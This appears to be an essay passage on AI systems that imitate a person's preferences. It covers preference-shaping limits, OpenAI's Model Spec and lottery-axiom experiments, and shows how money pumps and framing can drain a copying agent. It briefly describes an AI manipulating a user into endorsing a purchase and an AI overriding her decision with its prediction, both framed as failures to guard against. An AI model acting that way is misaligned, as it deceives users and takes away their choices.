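*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with the world, including AI. An AI may therefore change Ruth's preferences as well as observe them or ask about them. For example, people tend to grow fonder of whatever they picked and cooler towards what they turned down, especially if they had only a slight preference to begin with. If Ruth's copy signs a lease for flat B when she is almost indifferent between the flats, she may soon prefer B. A later copy would learn that preference from her, although the first copy helped to create it.

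The paper describes the process as

(*x*′, θ′, *b*′) ~ P(· | *x*, θ, *b*, *a*, *m*)

where *x* is the state of the world, θ is the person's preferences and *b* is their beliefs. The AI takes action *a*, and *m* is the way it presents information and options. The marks on the left indicate values at the next moment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn rewards, the reward function usually stays fixed. Here the AI's action and its presentation can both affect what the person wants next.

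Preferences also have layers in this account. Ruth may want to stay in bed, have the goal of getting fit, think of herself as someone who finishes what she starts, and value her health. These can conflict, so an AI that satisfies only the want it can most easily observe may work against the rest.

*Constructive Alignment* draws on research by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who found that imitation methods give priority to the early preferences that people reveal when they demonstrate a task. A copy trained on Ruth's behaviour last year favours the preferences she had then. Regular retraining would keep the copy up to date, but it would then be learning from behaviour it had influenced. A copy that caused Ruth's changes could meet the condition that its policy equal hers just as well as one that only followed them.

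Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's demand for agreement, but requires agreement across times rather than across descriptions. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and *Constructive Alignment* warns that in practice the rule would often recommend doing nothing.

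The paper therefore proposes five limits on an AI's influence. One is the later endorsement mentioned in connection with regret. On its own, this would be easy to satisfy through manipulation, since an AI that bought Ruth a rowing machine could spend the next six months persuading her that she loved it. A second limit addresses this by restricting how far the AI may move her preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, both at any one time and in total.

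For example, suppose Ruth's enthusiasm for rowing is measured from 0 to 1 and would stay at 0.2 without the AI. With the AI it rises to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 over three months. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. If one rule limited the gap at any time to 0.4 and another limited the total to 0.5, the AI would break only the second rule.

The other limits require the AI to keep conflict between the layers of a person's preferences within bounds, to avoid making their factual errors worse, and to keep their options open when it is unsure what they want. Under the last limit, the AI would favour a six-month lease over a three-year one while Ruth was undecided about her commute.

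*Constructive Alignment* doesn't specify how large the limits should be, how to measure the layers, or which baseline to use. A baseline of no intervention makes sense for preventing manipulation, but the paper concedes that it is a poor guide when someone is already addicted, since helping that person might require changing their preferences a great deal. The paper also acknowledges that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. The framework identifies the decisions developers would have to make, but no experiment has yet shown that an AI built this way would serve people better.

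### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI took a practical position on these questions when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions run out. The Spec still treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document, so the Spec describes intended behaviour that ChatGPT doesn't reliably show.

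In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passages that bear most directly on regret. In them, OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, and also against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can say they might regret it and help them reflect, but it should not act as though the user had already made the decision it predicts.

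That last rule counts against a faithful copy, which acts on a prediction of what Ruth would do. It also counts against an AI that predicts her reflective choice, the one she would make after careful thought, and carries it out without asking. Both replace her decision with a prediction, however accurate. Ludwig and colleagues' thought partner fits the rule much better because it helps people reach their own conclusions.

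The Spec also covers a user whose instructions conflict over time. In its example, a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, then later asks for a lava cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should ask a simple question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask, because the original instruction was about impulsive orders. It also doesn't need to ask if the user mentions the earlier instruction when requesting the cake, because they have already made the exception clear.

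A choice-by-choice copy of this user would order the cake immediately. The Spec's model reminds the user of the earlier instruction but still follows the later one. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, so that an earlier instruction at least makes it considerably harder to change course.

The objection is persuasive for sweets, because the purpose of the first instruction was to restrain the person who would later want cake, and a two-second confirmation may not restrain anyone. It is less persuasive for Ruth's treatment, because she may have learned something since March, and a firm lock could force an old decision on her. A delay she had chosen herself, such as an hour's wait before any dessert order, would give her earlier instruction some force and still leave her free to have the cake.

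## Do people regard their own inconsistent choices as mistakes?

The right response to Ruth's conflicting choices depends partly on what she would think of them once she noticed the conflict. If she would disown one, an AI that imitates her would repeat a choice she rejects, but if she would stand by both, an AI that makes them consistent would override her. Economists and psychologists have studied this by showing people conflicts in their own choices and letting them choose again. Nearly all these experiments use lotteries, because researchers can then identify exactly which choice axiom someone has broken.

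### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage a pair of problems much like these. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. In the first problem, the safe option pays $20 whatever the number. The risky option pays $30 on numbers 1 to 20, nothing on 21 to 25, and $20 on the rest. The second problem is the same, except that numbers 26 to 100 pay nothing under either option.

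Some people choose the safe option in the first problem and the risky one in the second. This breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that outcomes shared by both options should not affect the choice. The options differ only on numbers 1 to 25, and each option's payoffs on those numbers are the same in both problems. Savage broke the principle too, then reversed one of his choices and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais thought the original pattern was reasonable, because only the first problem offers money for certain.

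In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage did. Participants made choices of this kind and then read the opposing argument, which was Savage's if they had broken the principle and Allais's if they had followed it. When they chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common response. But only 29 people took part and the choices were hypothetical, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*.

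The economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 people and real money. Before reading an argument, 60 people broke the principle. Afterwards 61 did, but more than half of them were people who had followed it before. Of the 60 who had broken the principle, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading the argument for Allais's side. Humphrey and Kruse published further evidence in 2025 that people often stand by such choices.

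Many people on both sides were therefore willing to treat their first answer as wrong. Since each read only the case against that answer, the experiment does not show what they would have thought after reading both sides. An AI could sway Ruth in the same way by giving her only one side of the argument.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), before showing participants any conflict, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which of 18 rules they wanted to follow. The rules were illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Six were choice axioms, six were control rules that prescribed the opposite, and six were meaningless rules that made the opposing pairs harder to spot. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B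 to C must prefer C to A.

For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine a later choice or to make that choice themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. They opted for the rule about 85 per cent of the time when it was an axiom and about 10 per cent of the time when it was a control rule.

Participants then chose among lotteries in 33 problems that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the axioms in them. Participants who had selected an axiom broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An AI that faithfully imitated these participants would have broken the axioms just as often, including axioms the participants had asked a machine to apply for them.

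Finally, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with the rule beside the choices that broke it. In one conflict, the lotteries were a 20 per cent chance of $10, a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. A participant might choose the $10 lottery when all three were available, but the $6 lottery when the $7 one wasn't offered. This breaks an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing an option the participant hadn't chosen changed their choice. The participant could change either choice, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

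In the 468 conflicts between their lottery choices and an axiom, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom 47 per cent of the time, dropped the axiom 13 per cent of the time and left the conflict in place 37 per cent of the time. In the 124 conflicts with control rules, they changed their choices 20 per cent of the time and dropped the rule 35 per cent of the time. When participants resolved a conflict by either changing their choices or dropping the rule, they kept the axiom in 79 per cent of cases and the control rule in 36 per cent.

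| Axiom | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Anyone who picks A over B and B over C picks A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Anyone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency | Anyone who picks A over B once does so every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
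| Branch independence | Replacing a part that both lotteries share does not change the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery does not change the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Pick the lottery that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount, and a better chance of reaching some | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

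(In the remaining cases, participants changed both the rule and the choices, or made changes that still broke the rule.)

People who leave a conflict in place do not necessarily stand by it. In a version of the experiment where keeping a choice for oneself cost $1, participants left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65 per cent at their last, probably partly because some had grown tired of revising.

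Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence alone with 500 people online. Participants selected it more often than its opposite, by 75 per cent to 25. But when they broke either rule, they changed their choices to fit it at the same rate, 31 per cent of the time. For this axiom, people's willingness to correct their choices might therefore reflect only a general readiness to obey a rule on the screen.

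### Which rules do people restore?

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They objected that the original test treated several conflicts from the same person as independent evidence and gave more weight to axioms with more lottery problems. Stochastic dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts, and giving every axiom equal weight would raise the overall rate of correction from 47 to about 57 per cent.

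Bayle and colleagues allowed for this and found that participants restored an axiom more often than its opposite only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They conclude that people treat violations of only these two axioms as mistakes.

The evidence against the other four is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Participants corrected 79 per cent of their conflicts with consistency, a higher rate than for transitivity. But so few people had selected the opposite of consistency that only seven conflicts with it were available for comparison. Bayle and colleagues say that consistency needs a larger sample.

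They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. This time 78 per cent selected the axiom, but 51 per cent selected its opposite, which suggests that many people misunderstood the rules or paid little attention. Participants who had selected and broken the axiom corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The difference supports the original finding, but these people still left their lottery choices in conflict with the axiom about four times in five.

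### Expected regret as a reason to break an axiom

An axiom can seem obvious until someone sees what following it might cost. Herweg and colleagues illustrate this with two lotteries, here called Blue and Red, whose prizes depend on the same draw:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Red | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Blue and Red both give a 20 per cent chance of €30. Blue gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and Red only 38 per cent, so stochastic dominance requires choosing Blue. But a person who chooses Blue may get nothing in the last column and see that Red would have paid €30, and wanting to avoid that experience is a reason to choose Red. This person expects the regret before choosing, unlike Ruth, who regretted the rowing machine in hindsight.

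Whether the reason is strong enough depends on how regret grows with the amount missed. Someone with Blue misses €9 in the first column and €30 in the last, while someone with Red misses €21 in the second and €9 in the third. If regret is proportional to the amount missed, its expected value is 7.62 for Blue and 7.98 for Red, so Blue is slightly better on this measure too. But suppose large misses hurt disproportionately, so that regret grows with the square of the amount:

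Blue: 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² ≈ 195

Red: 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² ≈ 122

A person who mainly wants to avoid regret would now choose Red. An earlier experiment used the same lotteries, but with prizes a third as large and in pounds. In that experiment, 42 per cent of 90 people chose Red.

Expected regret can also produce a preference cycle. Herweg and colleagues give another example, again with a single draw:

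| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Middling | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Sure | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A person might choose Middling over Bold to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14, and Sure over Middling to avoid getting €3 when they could have had €9. But the same person might choose Bold over Sure to avoid getting €9 when they could have had €24. Someone who valued money by its square root and minimised the expected square of the value missed would choose in exactly this cycle. When researchers gave 100 people the same choices with smaller prizes, 21 per cent chose in this cycle.

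Economists disagree about whether avoiding regret is rational. If it is, correcting these choices would expose the person to regret they have reason to avoid. Copying the choices would not always help either. If Ruth's AI chooses as she would and she never learns what the other lottery would have paid, it may give up a better chance of winning to spare her a regret she would not have felt.

### Breaking an axiom on purpose

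Herweg and colleagues adapted Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment to give people a better chance to see such reasons. Their main analysis covers 237 participants at the University of Bonn, who considered four axioms and no control rules. The instructions called the axioms "choice assistants". When participants could revise their choices, they saw all their choices relating to an axiom together, whether or not they had selected or broken it.

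On average, participants let an axiom determine their choice 61 per cent of the time. The rate was 83 per cent for stochastic dominance, 68 per cent for transitivity, 54 per cent for consistency and 40 per cent for branch independence. Consistency here meant treating two lotteries alike if they gave the same chances of the same prizes.

Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changed their choices to fit it. They call it intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still broke it. They count each participant's response to each axiom as one case, for a total of 948. In 59 per cent of cases, the person never broke the axiom, and in another 16 per cent the behaviour was ambiguous. The rest were clear violations, of which about 70 per cent were intentional. The intentional share was 45 per cent for dominance, 73 per cent for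 transitivity, 75 per cent for consistency and 91 per cent for branch independence.

About 45 per cent of participants had a clear pattern across all four axioms. Of these, 24 per cent never broke an axiom, 24 per cent broke at least one and corrected every violation, and 52 per cent broke at least one, always intentionally. This last group is about 23 per cent of all participants.

The label "intentional" may overstate how deliberate some of these choices were. It covers participants who never selected an axiom, broke it and then changed nothing. But as Nielsen and Rehbeck note, people who accept an axiom have little reason to select it if they expect to follow it anyway. If such a person broke the axiom by accident and was too tired to revise, their choices would look the same as a deliberate rejection.

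Herweg and colleagues answer that participants changed their view of the axiom in 29 per cent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 per cent of the mistakes. This is good evidence that some people considered an axiom and turned against it. But in the other 71 per cent of intentional cases, participants did not change their view of the axiom, so some of them may have done nothing.

### The same investment in different forms

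Ruth's framing effect involves two descriptions of one treatment. The closest evidence comes from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), in which 596 Cornell students made hypothetical retirement investments. The students faced the same choices in several forms. For example, one screen might show a 50 per cent chance of reaching a second 50 per cent chance, while another showed a single 25 per cent chance.

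When a student's answers differed between forms, the program showed both answers together and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. It also asked about some pairs that matched, to measure how often people change an answer just because they are asked about it.

The fullest results come from 237 students who returned two to four weeks later for a second session. They revised 46.0 per cent of the conflicting pairs of choices towards agreement but changed only 1.9 per cent of those that already agreed. By the end, the rate of conflict between forms had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible maximum. For one-stage and two-stage versions of the same chances, it fell from 26.1 to 8.9 per cent.

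Preference cycles fell even more, from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of the possible maximum. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the program invited the student to rank the options or tick a box to decline. Any ranking removes a cycle, so this fall doesn't prove that the students already had a ranking in mind.

When asked why they had changed a conflicting answer, students said 45.7 per cent of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4 per cent of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both explanations as support for consistency, but only the first clearly describes an error. When students kept conflicting answers, their most common explanation (56.8 per cent) was that the situations were different enough to justify the answers.

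One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Students sometimes made a different investment at age 50 if they had turned down a safe option at 35 than if they had never been given the earlier choice. The rate was 13.9 per cent at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Students may have kept comparing their options with the one they had turned down, as people do when they feel regret, although one model based on this idea failed to explain their choices.

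If reconsidering brings people closer to a stable reflective choice, their final answers should match between sessions more often than their initial ones. Among students who saw the same amounts of money both times, final answers matched only slightly more often, 77.7 per cent of the time compared with 72.5 per cent for initial answers.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the control rules. Critics, including Benjamin and colleagues, argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment gave people reasons to accept the axioms but none to reject them, and placing an axiom among silly rules may have made it more appealing. Herweg and colleagues left the control rules out, and fewer participants selected the axioms. But they also changed the wording, the pictures and the revision stage, so the control rules may not explain the whole difference.

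The choice of whom to count has a larger and clearer effect. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it, which excludes those most likely to reject it. When Herweg and colleagues removed from their own data the cases where the person had not selected the rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, including from 91 to 63 per cent for branch independence and from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance. The two experiments therefore measure partly different things, since Nielsen and Rehbeck's measures what people do when they break a rule they have accepted, while Herweg and colleagues' measures how many violations come from people who accept the rule at all.

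Herweg and colleagues also tested whether the way they displayed the lotteries mattered. Their main experiment showed which prizes would occur together, so participants could see what they might miss. Nielsen and Rehbeck had described each lottery separately, listing its prizes and their chances. When 112 other participants saw the Bonn lotteries in that plainer format, the intentional share changed little for transitivity, consistency and branch independence.

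The results for stochastic dominance were different. In the main experiment, 52 per cent of participants violated it at least once, but nobody did in the plainer format. That format hid which prizes coincided, which may have removed the reason to expect regret. It also made the better lottery easy to spot, so the result does not show whether people had originally chosen the worse one on purpose or had not noticed it was worse.

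The lotteries also differed. Bayle and colleagues suggest that two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity contained an option that was clearly better, so a violation was probably a slip that people would readily correct. Herweg and colleagues used lotteries that earlier researchers had designed so that regret would produce cycles. This difference makes it less surprising that people mostly corrected their cycles in Ohio and mostly kept them in Bonn. Neither set of lotteries was designed to test for a cycle like Ruth's, which comes from overlooking small differences in commuting time between flats.

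Bayle and colleagues also point to complexity. Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives involve simple comparisons, while the versions of dominance, independence and branch independence in the original experiment require people to think about mixtures of lotteries. People may fail to correct a violation because they don't see it, even with an explanation on the screen. When Benjamin and colleagues broke independence into easier steps, the Cornell students corrected many of their conflicts, which fits this idea.

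However, complexity does not fully explain why people reject the independence axiom. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, when participants' lottery choices conflicted with the axiom, those with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the axiom in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent and dropped the axiom in 30 per cent. The more careful reasoners were more likely to drop it, which suggests that people do not reject the axiom mainly because they misunderstand it.

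### Looking for mistakes without asking

An AI could not ask Ruth to review every pair of conflicting choices, so its designers might look for a quicker sign that she had made a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three such signs in experiments with more than 4,000 people. The signs were misunderstanding the options, having low confidence in the choice, and showing the same pattern in tasks that looked like lotteries but involved no risk and had one objectively best answer.

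The signs gave conflicting results. For example, the check for misunderstandings did not indicate that caution about small gambles was due to error, but the comparison with risk-free tasks did. The measure of confidence suggested that the people who lacked this caution were the ones making mistakes.

People often had low confidence because they were unsure whether they would win or found the options almost equally good, not because they thought they had chosen badly. An AI that treated Ruth's hesitation as a sign of error might therefore correct a good choice that she was only nervous about. The similarity between risky and risk-free tasks largely disappeared among people who understood that the risk-free tasks involved no risk. The check for misunderstandings was more reliable, but it missed a substantial share of the objectively poor choices.

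### From lotteries to larger decisions

These experiments involved small prizes or imaginary money, and most participants were students. The lotteries had exact prizes and probabilities, so researchers could tell when two options were the same. Ruth's decisions are less clear-cut. If a doctor stresses recovery, she might take that as information about the treatment that the leaflet doesn't give, so the two descriptions would not be equivalent to her. She may also care about things that a lottery leaves out, such as how her decision affects her family.

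The percentages also do not show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life, because the researchers picked problems likely to produce violations. They do not show what a particular person would do, either. Even for transitivity, where the case for calling violations mistakes is among the strongest, some people kept their cyclical choices after seeing them.

The experiments also depended on someone pointing out the conflict. If Ruth would never compare the two descriptions of her treatment on her own, even an AI that copied all of her conduct would keep making both choices until someone showed it the conflict.

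Even if Ruth agreed that her preferences among the flats contained a mistake, an AI would still not know which preference to change, because reversing any one of the three would remove the cycle. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants the rule and their choices together and let them decide what to change.

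## What copying cycles and framing effects costs the person

An AI that copies Ruth's preferences among the flats can lose her money, whether or not those preferences count as a mistake. Suppose she has reserved flat A, and a broker charges $1 to switch a reservation.

1. The broker offers to swap A for C. Ruth prefers C to A, so she pays $1.
2. The broker offers to swap C for B. She prefers B to C, so she pays another $1.
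3. The broker offers to swap B for A. She prefers A to B, so she pays a third dollar.

Ruth now has the reservation she started with and $3 less, and the broker can make the first offer again. A few rounds by phone would take her most of an hour. Software that takes one second per swap could complete a thousand rounds in 50 minutes and lose $3,000.

The broker has to offer the flats in pairs, because Ruth takes B when she sees all three together. But the money pump can still work if her answers vary. A choice-by-choice copy has no memory, so if it accepts each swap only 80 per cent of the time, the broker can repeat any offer it refuses. A full round then takes 3.75 offers on average instead of three. A smoothed copy, which always makes Ruth's usual choice, accepts every swap the first time.

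### What the argument assumes

Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends that conclusion but finds the three-swap version unconvincing, because it relies on a person treating each offer as the only choice they will ever make. If Ruth knew all three offers in advance, she could reason backwards. Once she held B, she would pay to return to A, so accepting the second swap would leave her with A. She prefers C to A, so she would refuse it and keep C. She would be no worse off, because she would have paid $1 for a flat she likes better.

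Gustafsson therefore describes a pump that works even on people who look ahead. The broker announces three offers, and makes each one only if Ruth has refused the one before:

1. Pay $1 to keep A, with no further offers.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

Ruth could keep A without paying by refusing all three offers. But she knows she would accept the third, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would then leave her with B. She prefers A to B even after paying $1, so she accepts the first offer and pays $1 for a flat she already had. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers could cost her more than $1 million, provided that small changes in money never alter her preferences among the flats.

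These arguments work only if Ruth is willing to pay at least a little for whichever flat she prefers and her preferences stay the same while she trades. She must also not mind paying for a flat she could have kept for free, since someone who minded might refuse the first offer. Gustafsson argues that it would be irrational to let the fact that she could have kept it for free affect her choice.

The most disputed assumption is decision-tree separability, which says that the rational choice now depends only on what can still happen. On this view, Ruth cannot rationally refuse a swap just because it would complete a cycle. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that someone who recognises a money pump can simply refuse to trade, even if that sometimes means keeping an option they like less. Gustafsson thinks this response fails once its supporters explain how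 it works.

Cubitt and Sugden (2001) show in *On money pumps* that behaviour can break all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Such behaviour can also be what they call maximally opportunist, so a person can avoid pumps without turning down every trade. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that an AI system can avoid exploitation even if its preferences don't all fit on one consistent scale.

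This dispute is about what a rational person may do, and it doesn't protect a choice-by-choice copy. The copy's choices are separable because it cannot take earlier offers into account, and it also doesn't anticipate offers that the broker hasn't yet mentioned. The broker can therefore take money from the copy with the simple pump that Gustafsson finds unconvincing as an argument about people.

### How soon would Ruth notice?

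A whole-conduct copy, which reproduces Ruth's behaviour over time, stops paying when she would have stopped, so its losses depend on how quickly she would catch on. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview in which Lichtenstein tried a money pump on a student. The student had repeatedly chosen a bet with a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over one with an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600, but he priced the safer bet at 400 points and the riskier one at 550. When Lichtenstein pointed out the conflict, the student said he had no qualms about it.

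She then sold him the long shot for 550 points, exchanged it for the safe bet, and bought that back for 401. This left him 149 points down, which he noticed before the first round ended. He agreed that he might change something, but he couldn't decide what. He still preferred to play the safe bet, and cutting his price for the long shot to 399 points would have misstated what it was worth to him.

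This student probably noticed sooner than most people would, because Lichtenstein had just explained the conflict and told him the name of the game. She also assumed that he would pay as much to buy a bet as he would ask to sell it. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, which can stop a pump. Ruth wants at least $15 to sell her long-shot raffle ticket and $8 to sell the other. If she would pay only $7 to buy the long shot back, a trader who had just paid her $8 for the other ticket would lose money by starting another round.

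Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, tested whether people learn from money pumps, which are cycles of trades that lose them money. Their participants, whose choices conflicted with the prices they put on bets, went through such cycles. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that people who lost money every time soon gave answers that nobody could exploit and applied the lesson to new bets. In later work by Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and a colleague, the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren also found that explaining money pumps with made-up examples had a similar effect, even when nobody lost money.

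These results suggest that an obvious money pump would not cost a whole-conduct copy much, but less obvious losses might continue for longer. Loomes and colleagues point out that participants in these experiments lost money obviously and within minutes. They argue that such obvious pumping is mostly limited to confidence tricks outside the laboratory, and that people probably avoid those through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

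In their own experiment, people traded in repeated markets where nobody used them as a money pump. With experience, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not become less common. An experienced trader could therefore be easier to pump, because they would still have conflicting preferences but would have lost some of the reluctance to sell at low prices or buy at high prices that makes them hard to exploit.

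Playing for money doesn't remove a trader's opportunity to profit either. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, pooled earlier experiments and found that participants' choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them 41 per cent of the time when their pay did not depend on the bets, and 36 per cent when it did. They argue that the conflicts in the paid experiments generally fit stable preferences with random errors. Even so, a trader can profit from a random conflict if the choice and the prices are all binding.

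A trader can also exploit conflicts in either direction. If someone chooses the long shot but puts a higher price on the safe bet, the trader sells them the safe bet, swaps it for the long shot and buys the long shot back for less. Braga notes in *Preference Reversal* (2003) that Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985) concentrated on the total number of conflicts. That total is what matters to a trader, while psychologists are usually more interested in whether one direction is more common.

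The copy's speed matters more if Ruth would notice her losses only after a certain time. If she would notice during the second round of swaps, her whole-conduct copy loses at most $6, however fast it trades. But suppose she would notice only when she read her bank statement after 30 days. Trading by phone, at one round a day, she would lose $90. A copy that took three seconds per round would complete 864,000 rounds in that time and lose nearly $2.6 million, or all the money in her account if she had less. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the copy check its losses after as many trades as Ruth would make in a month, instead of after a calendar month.

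### Measuring exploitability from receipts

Ordinary shopping can also give a trader something to exploit. In 2011 the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a money pump index, which measures how much money a trader could extract from a shopper's inconsistent purchases. Suppose Ruth buys packets of coffee and tea in two different weeks:

| | Coffee price | Tea price | Ruth buys | She pays | The other week's basket would cost |
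|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $6 | $4 | 2 coffee, 1 tea | $16 | $14 |
| Week 2 | $4 | $6 | 1 coffee, 2 tea | $16 | $14 |

In the first week, she could have bought the second basket for less, so her choice suggests she prefers the first. In the second week, her choice suggests the opposite. A trader with access to both weeks' prices could buy each basket in the week it cost $14 and sell it to her at the other week's price of $16. The trader would make $4 on her total spending of $32, so the index is 12.5 per cent.

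The index measures a profit a trader could make, not a loss Ruth has suffered, since she would pay $32 with or without the trader. The index also treats her tastes as fixed, although a visit from a friend who drinks tea would explain her second basket. An AI trained on both receipts without knowing about the friend would learn that Ruth sometimes buys more of whatever is more expensive, and might keep buying that way when nobody was visiting.

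A similar problem arises with swaps that look like a money pump. A contributor to the online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping* argues that people may trade money for small benefits that an observer can't easily see. Ruth might enjoy imagining herself in each new flat and think an evening of this is worth $3. If her AI makes the same swaps while she is at work, she pays the $3 and misses the enjoyment.

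### Choosing the words that sell

Framing effects can cost Ruth money without any cycle. Suppose a hotel charges $100 for a room and $110 for a room with breakfast. When the booking page shows the $100 price and offers breakfast for $10 more, Ruth declines. When it shows the $110 price and offers $10 off for going without breakfast, she declines that too, and so buys the breakfast. Her copy does the same, so the hotel can control whether the copy buys breakfast by how it words the offer. If the hotel always uses the second page, Ruth pays an extra $200 over 20 nights.

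The money pump leaves Ruth with the same reservation and less money, which is plainly a loss. In the hotel case, she gets 20 breakfasts, so whether she loses anything depends on what they are worth to her. We can't tell from her choices, because she turned down breakfast at $10 on one page and kept it at the same price on the other. Framing may therefore cause large losses that no one can measure. More is at stake when the decision is about Ruth's medical treatment.

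A seller who also buys things back can use wording to make Ruth lose money. Suppose her copy will pay $20 for an insurance policy described as paying 90 of every 100 claims, but will sell the same policy back for $12 when it is described as rejecting 10 of every 100. Each purchase and resale costs Ruth $8, and the seller needs only one product and two descriptions. This works only if the change of wording lowers the copy's asking price by more than Ruth's usual reluctance to sell raises it.

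Remembering earlier trades helps here only if the copy recognises that both descriptions refer to the same policy, and a seller has no reason to show the two descriptions side by side.

Irrelevant numbers can have a similar effect. Loomes and colleagues cite research in which arbitrary numbers kept influencing how much people said a product was worth, even in repeated markets. They also describe shaping effects, in which people move their valuations towards prices they have already seen, although they learn nothing useful from those prices. A letting agent could exploit this by showing Ruth's copy several expensive flats before the one the agent wanted to let. A whole-conduct copy would be vulnerable to this if Ruth was. A choice-by-choice copy would forget the expensive flats, but the agent could get around that by listing them on the same page as the offer.

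Experience in a trade does not reliably protect people from such effects. Loomes and colleagues mention a study by the economist John List in which professional sports card dealers showed a "more is less" effect, where adding items to a bundle makes people value it less. An AI that copies an experienced buyer could still inherit such weaknesses.

### Is the copy more exposed than Ruth?

Over a series of offers, a choice-by-choice copy can be exploitable even when the person it copies is not. A defender of copying can correctly reply that Ruth is just as exposed as her copy to any single offer. An offer that would take money from the copy would also take it from her, so using the copy for that offer costs her nothing extra.

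For example, the person whose ranking of A, B and C changes from day to day would stop after at most two swaps, holding that day's favourite. Their choice-by-choice copy accepts each swap in the cycle two-thirds of the time, so a broker who repeats refused offers can take it through the whole cycle in 4.5 offers on average, then start again the same day. The copy matches the person's probabilities for every separate choice but loses money that the person would have kept.

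A copy that samples its choices can also lose money through rare slips. Suppose Ruth accidentally buys a worthless $1 upgrade once in every thousand offers. She would stop listening after the third or fourth offer, so the slip hardly matters. But a seller who could make 100,000 offers to her choice-by-choice copy would collect about $100. A smoothed copy would always refuse, because Ruth usually does, but it is the easiest copy to exploit through her cycle.

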